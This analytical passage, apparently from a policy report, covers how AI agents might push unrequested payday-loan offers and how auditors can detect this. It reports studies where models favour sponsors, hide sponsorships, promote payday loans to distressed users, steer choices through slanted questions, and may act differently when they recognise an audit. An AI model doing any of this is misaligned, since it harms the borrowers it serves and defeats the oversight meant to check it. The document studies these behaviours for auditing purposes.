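*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which examines how models learn to please people, describes a user who wants to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency. The model expresses concern, the user insists that they have done their research, and the model then helps them compare lenders without mentioning the risk again. The paper counts this as a failure because the model dropped its concern as soon as the user pushed back. It recommends that the model examine the plan before helping with the search. That may go too far for a competent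 adult who has asked for a loan and heard the warning once. Stating the possible loss plainly and then helping would respect the user's autonomy better than dropping the concern or withholding help until the user gives in.

Operators could also train an agent on whether people accept its offers, since acceptance is quick and easy to measure. For *Proactive Agent* (2024), Lu and colleagues asked people to accept or reject a model's unrequested suggestions, then used their answers to train another model to judge such suggestions. This is reasonable for an offer to tidy some files, but with loans it rewards whatever makes people say yes, even if the loan doesn't serve them.

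Suppose an agent can send one of two messages to 100 workers. The plain message gives the total cost of five renewals, and 10 people accept, of whom the loan suits 9. The other message says only "Cover it tonight for $27", and 30 people accept, of whom the loan suits 15. With the figures used above, and $1 for each interruption, the results are:

| Message | Accepted | Suited | Total value to the 100 workers |
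|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with renewal costs | 10 | 9 | +$50 |
| "Cover it tonight for $27" | 30 | 15 | −$1,450 |

Training on acceptance would favor the second message by three to one, even though that message leaves the workers far worse off. The agent would learn to leave out the renewal costs without being told to, because messages that omit them get more acceptances. If it could also choose the timing, it might learn to write on the evening when the money runs out.

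Rating the quality of an agent's answers may not reveal that its advice is unsuitable for the user. *Sell Me This Stock* replayed 23-turn investment conversations with eight models, using both real and manipulated market data. With the manipulated data, 65–99% of the advice didn't fit the user's stated risk tolerance. Standard quality scores hardly changed, because they measured whether a stock was generally relevant, not whether it was too risky for that user. A loan offer can likewise be relevant, polite and accurate but unsuitable for the worker.

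### Waiting to see how the loan turns out

An operator could reward the agent based on what happens after the offer. In the worker's case, it might check after three months whether the worker had repaid the loan, how much they had paid in fees, and whether they were glad they had borrowed. It would have to count fees across all the worker's accounts, because the Brazilian payment reminders cut card fees but raised overdraft fees. It would also need the comparison group that received no offer. Otherwise, it could reward the agent for offering loans to people who would have been fine without them.

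The delay slows training. Five renewals take twelve weeks, and by then the operator may have replaced the model. Some borrowers will have closed their accounts or stopped answering surveys, and they may well be the ones who fared worst. The operator would also have to keep sensitive financial data for longer.

Simulation can shorten the wait. In a 2025 study that Wu and colleagues cite, Liang and colleagues tested "hindsight simulation", which shows raters a plausible outcome before they judge an assistant's advice. In tests on shopping, restaurant and course recommendations, the method produced more useful advice than asking for ratings straight away. For the worker, a simulated outcome might show $207 leaving the account on the 28th and the rent payment failing two days later. The method depends on an accurate simulation. If the operator's simulated borrowers repay more reliably than real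 ones, the agent will learn to offer too many loans.

### The commission test as a training target

Developers could train a model directly to pass the commission test, so that it makes the same offer whether or not anybody pays. They would show it two copies of the worker's situation that differ only in whether the payday lender pays the operator, and penalise any difference in how often it offers the loan or how it describes the loan. This uses the measure of commercial influence that Qiu and Mei defined. The training should also include cases where a bank pays the operator not to mention the 4% savings account.

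Such training would keep commissions from lowering the offer rule's threshold. If an operator counted a $10 commission as a gain on every loan, whether or not the loan suited the worker, the payday loan's threshold would fall from about 0.81 to 0.74. The agent would then make offers to workers with a 0.75 or 0.80 chance of a good match, and those offers would on average lose the workers money while earning money for the operator. A model that passes the commission test would treat those workers the same whether or not the lender paid a commission.

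Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the training pairs should compare a sponsor with no sponsor, not just a large commission with a small one. Many models responded strongly to the instruction about sponsors but hardly at all to the commission rate, so a test that varied only the rate could make them seem impartial.

Passing the test is not enough, because an agent that recommends payday loans to everyone, even when no lender pays for it, would also pass. Developers would have to combine the test with the offer rule or rewards based on outcomes. The test also assumes that the model has information about the payment in one case and not in the other. If an operator uses commissions to choose which lenders the model can see, the model might treat those lenders fairly and still never mention the credit union.

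### Steering through the question

An agent can also influence a choice by deciding what to ask. Li tested this with simulated shoppers choosing between two products. Each product was better on one feature, and the two were equal on a third. GPT-6 Sol wrote one question about the shopper's priorities, and a recommender that wasn't told who the sponsor was chose a product based on the answer.

In one example, headphones A cost $103 and headphones B cost $114. B is much more comfortable, A is much better on another feature, and both have the same battery life. If the agent asks "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?", a shopper who cares most about A's strong feature may still truthfully answer "comfort". The recommender then picks B, which fits the answer. A would suit the shopper better, but the agent never asked about the feature that mattered most to them.

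With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 16 of the 40 cases. The mild commercial instruction did not change that number, and the model still asked about both important features in 39 cases. When Li explicitly told the model to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's, the number rose to 28. This instruction left 12 simulated shoppers worse off and none better off. A second model given the same questions and answers made identical choices, so the influence came from the questions.

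An AI judge then checked 20 of the slanted cases and found every final recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. When the judge also considered whether the question had covered the important trade-off, it marked all 20 as failing. Training that rewards a model only for matching its recommendation to the user's answers could therefore fail to correct this kind of steering.

The experiment is small, its shoppers aren't real, and the damage appeared only when Li asked for it. Still, the experiment shows how an agent could favor a payday lender without slanting the final comparison. The lender's advantage is speed, so the agent might ask, "Which matters more, getting the money tonight or applying by phone?" If the worker said tonight, as expected, the payday loan would look like the right answer. Asking about both speed and total cost would be fairer to the credit union.

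One remedy is to decide in advance which questions the agent asks about credit. It could always ask how soon the worker needs the money, whether the bill can wait and how much they can spare each payday. In Li's experiment, asking a neutral second question when the first had left too much uncertain removed nearly all of the damage, but shoppers had to answer an extra question in 60% of the slanted cases. Asking the neutral question first worked just as well.

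### Limits that don't depend on the model

An operator can enforce some rules in ordinary software, so they hold even if training fails. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes goals that designers trade off against each other from those they impose as hard constraints. Designers can trade off a loan's convenience against its price, but they should treat the worker's permission as a hard constraint, because no expected profit or benefit justifies the agent ignoring a clear instruction not to offer loans.

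For the worker, the software might block offers of specific loans until they ask to borrow, remove any loan whose total cost exceeds their limit, and refuse to submit an application without their confirmation. The agent could still be wrong about whether a loan suits them, but it couldn't sign them up for one on its own. However, a cost cap that blocks a bad payday loan would also block the same loan in an emergency.

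Software can also disclose payments that the model leaves out. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched for advertising in the outside tools that agents use to look up products and services. They found evidence of ads on only 0.57% of the 101,363 open remote connections they examined. But only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they analysed had an explicit sponsored label, and 65% of the links hid their destination. Even a model trained never to favor a sponsor can't disclose or discount a payment it can't detect.

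Pouryousef and colleagues propose that each tool attach a tag to every paid item, stating who the advertiser is, why the item appeared and where the link leads. The app would display the tag regardless of what the model wrote. This would help disclose the sponsorship that models in the flight experiment often left out, as long as the companies behind the tools filled in the tags honestly.

Framing is much harder to control with software. A filter can detect a lender's name or an application link, but it will struggle to detect a warning worded to make the worker ask about borrowing. It will then treat the loan that follows as one the worker requested.

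## How unprompted offers can be audited

To check any rule on unprompted offers, an auditor has to establish four facts about an agent: how often it offers credit nobody asked for, who gets the offers, when they're made, and whether a lender's payment changes the agent's responses. Because a model can respond differently to the same message, the auditor needs hundreds or thousands of conversations to establish any of these. The auditor also needs a definition of an offer that two people would apply in the same way, and should decide before the test, for example, whether a bare mention of borrowing counts.

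The auditor also has to choose which group of users to measure the offers against. An agent that makes unrequested loan offers to 5,000 of its 10 million users in a month has reached 0.05% of them. If all 5,000 were among the 100,000 users who ran short of money that month, it has reached 5% of the people most likely to accept.

### Simulated customers who differ in one trait

An auditor can create two fictional customers with the same two years of transactions, the same $180 shortfall and the same first message. The auditor then changes one detail, such as whether the customer has used a payday lender before or whether they hear from the agent on the 1st or the 14th. If the agent offers loans more often to one of them over many conversations, that detail probably caused the difference. Outside researchers can run this test on any public product, though they may struggle to give a fictional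 customer a convincing bank account.

The auditor first needs to know how much the agent's output varies when nothing has changed. In a survey of ads in the outside tools that agents use, Pouryousef and colleagues sent the same queries repeatedly to 171 tools and found that the ads hardly changed, with an average overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell by 0.42 when they changed the topic and by 0.40 when they changed only the purpose, for example by adding an intention to buy. A simulated worker who writes "I'm short this month" may therefore see different products from one who writes "Where can I borrow $180?", and only the first message tests for unprompted offers.

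Simulated customers can't show how common a problem is among real users, because the auditor chooses who they are. Testing many traits also produces false alarms. With 20 unrelated traits and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the chance of at least one spurious finding is about 64%. The auditor should pick a few traits in advance, or retest any surprising result with new conversations.

### How many conversations are enough

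If an agent makes no unrequested loan offers in 300 test conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the conventional 95% confidence level. An agent with a true rate of p would make no offers in 300 conversations with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations, so an auditor who wants to rule out a rate above 0.1% needs about 3,000 conversations without an offer.

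Making a prohibited offer in just 1% of conversations can do a lot of damage in a popular product. If 2 million users run short of money in a month and each has one conversation about it, 20,000 of them would get a prohibited offer. If 15% of those offers led to a loan the person would not otherwise have taken, that would be 3,000 extra loans a month.

Comparing two groups takes more trials than checking one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two offer rates, the number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

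n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference (the power) at 80%. Telling a 5% offer rate from an 8% one takes about 1,050 conversations per group. With 100 per group, the auditor would detect the difference about one time in seven.

These calculations assume that the conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Running one script 300 times shows little about how the agent responds to workers who describe their problem differently.

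### Switching the payment off

To apply the commission test, the auditor runs each case twice, once with a lender paying the operator and once without, and counts the pairs in which the agent's behaviour changed. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, there are 40 in which the agent makes an offer only when the lender pays and 15 in which it makes one only when the lender doesn't. If payment made no difference, those 55 pairs should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance in roughly one audit in a thousand. The auditor can use the same method to detect silence, by counting how often the agent stops mentioning the 4% account when another bank pays the operator.

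Andreas Maier and colleagues ran a partial version of this test in *Just Ask for a Table*, their replication of Wu and colleagues' experiments on sponsored products. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to advise flight customers at four levels of wealth, with commissions of 1%, 10% and 20%, and ran 100 trials of each combination. Averaged across the wealth levels, the model recommended the sponsored flight in 64% of trials at the lowest commission and 63% at the highest. The margin of error on that difference is about 5 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a small effect. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 percentage points. The booking site had sponsors in every trial, so the experiment didn't compare payment with no payment.

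This method could check OpenAI's statement, recorded by Qiu and Mei, that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. An outsider could compare answers on the Free plan, which may carry ads, with answers on a paid plan that has none. But the plans may also differ in their models and features, so a difference in the answers wouldn't prove that the ads caused it. OpenAI could run a much more reliable comparison by turning ads off for a random half of the test accounts on the same plan.

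The operator has to remove the payment's influence everywhere, including from the list of lenders the agent can search. An outside auditor may not know where to look for that influence. Of the 6,499 ads that Pouryousef and colleagues examined, 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure they checked for, such as a sponsored label or the advertiser's name. They also couldn't verify whether anyone had paid. An auditor needs the operator's contracts and invoices to check that.

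### Reading the logs and the instructions

Logs record what happened to real customers, so an inspector can count the loan offers an agent made before any request and check the customer's account balance at the time of each offer. The inspector may then find the reason for a pattern in the system prompt, such as a line telling the agent to mention a particular lender when someone is short of money.

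A system prompt that tells an agent to protect customers is weaker evidence that it does so. When Maier and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, it still recommended the sponsored flight in 26% of trials, down from 45%. An inspector who read only the instruction would have thought customers were much better protected than they were.

Ordinary logs don't show what the agent left out. If it never mentions a 4% account, an inspector will find no message about it. The operator would have to record each time the agent considered making an offer, which products it could see and what it decided. The operator would also need to keep old versions of the system prompt, because the prompt may have changed since an offer was made.

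Even complete logs can't always show why an agent made an offer. If loan offers cluster on the 14th of the month, the agent might be targeting people when they are desperate, or most shortfalls might occur then. An auditor could test this by giving the agent simulated customers with the same forecast shortfall on different dates.

### Withholding offers from some users

None of these methods shows whether the offers leave people better off. To find out, the operator has to withhold offers from randomly chosen users and, a few months later, compare their fees and arrears with those of users who received offers. Users who get no offers can still ask for a loan, so the trial doesn't deny anyone credit.

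The trial has to be large because most people turn an offer down. Suppose offers lead to 15 extra loans per 100 eligible users, and each of those loans costs the borrower $40 more in fees than it saves. The average loss across all eligible users is then only $6. If the standard deviation of users' total fees is $120, the auditor needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss.

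The auditor must compare everyone who was eligible, including those who ignored the offer. Comparing borrowers with people who declined would be misleading, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. The operator should also commit in advance to what it will measure. Measuring only loan fees would make every loan look harmful, because it would leave out any late charges or lost wages that the loan prevented.

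A trial like this can show that offers cost people money, but not whether the wording, the timing or the lender's payment caused the loss. An operator could find out by adding groups, such as one that gets the same offers from an agent with no sponsor, but each extra group needs thousands more users.

### Payday lenders in 1,158 of 1,200 replies

Maier and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which the system prompt tells a model to promote payday lenders and a user describes serious money problems. They counted a promotion in all 200 replies from two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and in 958 of 1,000 replies from ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. No model's rate was below 79%. With 200 out of 200, the true rate for the two OpenAI models together is unlikely to be below 98.5%, so chance is not the main uncertainty.

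The way Maier and colleagues counted promotions is a bigger concern. Their software searched each reply for the names of two lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, or for the phrases "payday loan", "payday lender" and "title loan". A reply that said "avoid payday loans and call a credit union" would count as a promotion. They read 30 random replies and put the overcount below 2%, but that sample is too small to support the figure. Even if all 30 had been counted correctly, the error rate could have been nearly 10%. They would have needed about 150 replies without a mistake to support a figure below 2%.

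The models had instructions to promote the lenders, so most of the 1,158 mentions were probably promotions. But as in Wu and colleagues' original experiment, the count doesn't measure how prominent each mention was or how often real companies give such instructions.

The replication is at least as useful for what went wrong along the way. When Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the experiments from the published description, they made three errors that no error message revealed:

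- They gave an AI judge, the model that classified the replies, too little room to answer. It used up its allowance on reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded the reply as "unclear". The share of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%, when they expected about 65%.
- Some models' answers arrived in a different field from the one the software read. The software stored a blank, which no judge ever saw, and those models seemed to bring up sponsored flights less often than they did.
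- One judge read the model's private reasoning along with its reply. The reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, so the judge concluded that the customer had learned of the sponsorship. The rate of concealment came out at 3% instead of about 96%.

All three errors made the models look better than they were. Maier and colleagues noticed them because their figures disagreed with published ones. An operator auditing its own new agent would have no published figures for comparison and little reason to question a good result, so it should give an outside auditor the code and every raw reply along with the final percentages.

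An audit can also go out of date. Wu and colleagues' figures implied a base rate of about 71% for GPT-4o's sponsored flight recommendations. But Maier and colleagues later measured 45%, and they suspect that OpenAI had changed the model without renaming it. An operator that updates its agent every month would need to repeat at least part of the audit just as often.

### When AI judges disagree

Auditors will probably rely on AI judges to find the offers, because people can't read a million conversations. Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same replies, 1,000 from the experiment on recommendations and 1,000 from the one in which customers had already chosen a flight.

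| Judge | Replies recommending the sponsored flight | Replies concealing the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 65% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 33% |

The judges agreed fairly well on whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight at all. They disagreed much more about concealment, which calls for interpretation. Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

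kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For concealment, the kappa between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4o was 0.14. The two must have agreed on about 70% of replies, but they would have agreed on about 65% by chance, because one labeled 95% of replies "not concealed" and the other labeled 67% that way.

Even a good AI judge can overcount unprompted offers when they are rare. Suppose 1% of conversations contain an unrequested loan offer, and the judge catches 90% of those conversations but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag about 2.9% of all conversations, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of those flags would be wrong. Before relying on a judge, an auditor should have people label a few hundred conversations and use the labels to estimate how often the judge misses offers and how often it flags conversations wrongly. Checking whether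 two AI judges agree is a poor substitute, because both may make the same mistakes.

Some findings hold whichever judge classifies the replies. In another experiment, the customer asked the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open-weight models, and the new rate was below 2% under all three judges. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the table, since the customer also told the model to choose by price.

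Maier and colleagues didn't test the request on loans, and they doubt that people in financial distress can compare products. The request could improve the agent's answer, but it couldn't stop the agent from bringing up a loan first, because a worker who asks for a table of loans has already raised the subject of borrowing. An auditor could still test whether the request helps once a worker has decided to borrow.

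### Equal approvals and unequal offers

Credit discrimination audits often compare approval rates. An agent can treat two groups unequally before anyone applies, by choosing which loan to mention. In this invented example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 workers with similar finances, all of whom run short:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the credit union's $2 loan | 300 | 150 |
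| Offered the payday lender's $27 loan | 100 | 250 |
| Approved, of those who applied | 90% | 90% |

Both groups get 400 offers and the lenders approve the same share of applicants, so neither figure looks suspicious. But if the same share of each group accepts every type of offer and repays on time, group B pays more than twice as much in fees. A fairness audit should therefore compare offers by what they cost the borrower. It should also count the people who would have qualified for the cheaper loan but never heard of it.

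In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. It mainly protects applicants, so it is hard to apply to someone who never received an offer. Until this year, a lender could also violate the Act through disparate impact, which means using a neutral policy that harms one group more than another without good reason. CBM's *Regulatory Dispatch* (2026), a bulletin for banks, reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under the Act. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and the Fair Housing Act and state laws still apply. The Fair Housing Act covers housing, so it would not help a worker who needs $180 for an electricity bill.

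This change makes a gap like the one in the table, taken from an operator's logs, weaker evidence under federal law, though it may still matter under state law. Tests with simulated customers are now relatively more useful in court. If two simulated customers differ only in that their names suggest different ethnicities, and the agent regularly shows one of them the more expensive loan, the agent has treated them differently because of the name. A court might still have to decide whether a lender "intended" something its model learned without instruction.

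Changing names won't reveal every form of discrimination, because an agent with access to transactions can also respond to neighbourhood, language or donations to a church. The auditor should vary these too, and run enough conversations to find modest gaps. Maier and colleagues found that all ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight more often to wealthier customers, but with about 50 trials per group, only three gaps were statistically significant on their own, each larger than 20 percentage points. A discrimination audit of that size would usually miss a gap of 5 points.

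### Agents that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects an audit. Joe Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, though less reliably than people could. A simulated worker with round-number wages, only a few days of transactions and a request for help without typing errors would be easy to spot. The operator's own software could also recognise new accounts or an auditor's internet address and withhold the offers, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions when they detected a laboratory test.

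An auditor can make a test harder for the model to recognise by reusing real conversations, with the customers' permission and identifying details removed, and changing only the trait being tested. An auditor who reads the model's reasoning may see that it suspects a test, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

A better check is to compare test results with logs of real conversations. If an agent makes no unrequested offers in 3,000 simulated conversations but makes them in 4% of similar real ones, the tests aren't reproducing its real behaviour. The cause might be a model that detects tests, an operator that changes its agent's behaviour during them, or simulated customers who don't resemble real ones. In each case, the auditor shouldn't rely on the 3,000 clean results. This comparison requires logs, which an outsider usually can't get.

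### Who can demand access

Regulators can get such records through supervision. *Supervision Policy Blueprint* (2026), by the American advocacy group Protect Borrowers, describes supervision as essentially the ability to request and review a regulated company's data without a subpoena. The group argues that states have a great deal of this power but have traditionally used it in limited ways.

State examiners matter most for the worker's loan because states license payday lenders. They also supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the state regulators' association, released the guide Pape describes, with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The guide covers both state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank companies,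 according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. An examiner could start from it when requesting a payday lender's system prompts and logs. Some companies may have little to hand over. In a survey reported by NMP's *Conference of State Bank Supervisors*, a mortgage trade news page, only 40% of smaller lenders had ongoing monitoring of their AI, compared with 80% of larger ones.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on November 4, 2026. *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), named after the agency's term for advanced AI, covers credit decisions and customer service, and has sections on testing, documentation and auditability. It fills part of the gap in federal guidance that RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) had criticised in May.

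The OCC's framework gives bank examiners questions to ask but doesn't create enforceable standards for banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It lets a bank classify risk by the possible consequences and by how much control the bank has handed over, rather than by the technology's sophistication. Under that approach, an agent that submits loan applications should get closer scrutiny than one that explains overdraft fees, even if both run on the same model. Federal oversight of nonbank lenders is less certain because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is shrinking, according to the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS).

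In Britain, the FCA can require information from the firms it authorises and can order a review by an independent expert at the firm's expense. It could use these powers to obtain logs from an authorised lender and make it run the commission test. The FCA has less routine access to a general assistant whose operator is not authorised, although it can investigate whether the operator needs to be.

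Outside researchers mostly have to work with what the public can see. Maier and colleagues could access only two of the four OpenAI models in the original study. Pouryousef and colleagues had to leave out 159,724 connections that required a login, and tools that handle people's finances are likely to be among them. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines for research into systemic risks, but this covers an assistant only if it falls into one of those categories.

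Researchers with no special access can test whether an agent offers loans to simulated customers. But they can't turn off a lender's payments to find out whether payment changes the advice, or withhold offers from real users to find out whether the advice costs people money. A regulator could require the operator to run both tests, let independent researchers choose the test cases without warning the operator, and give them the raw replies so they can repeat the count.
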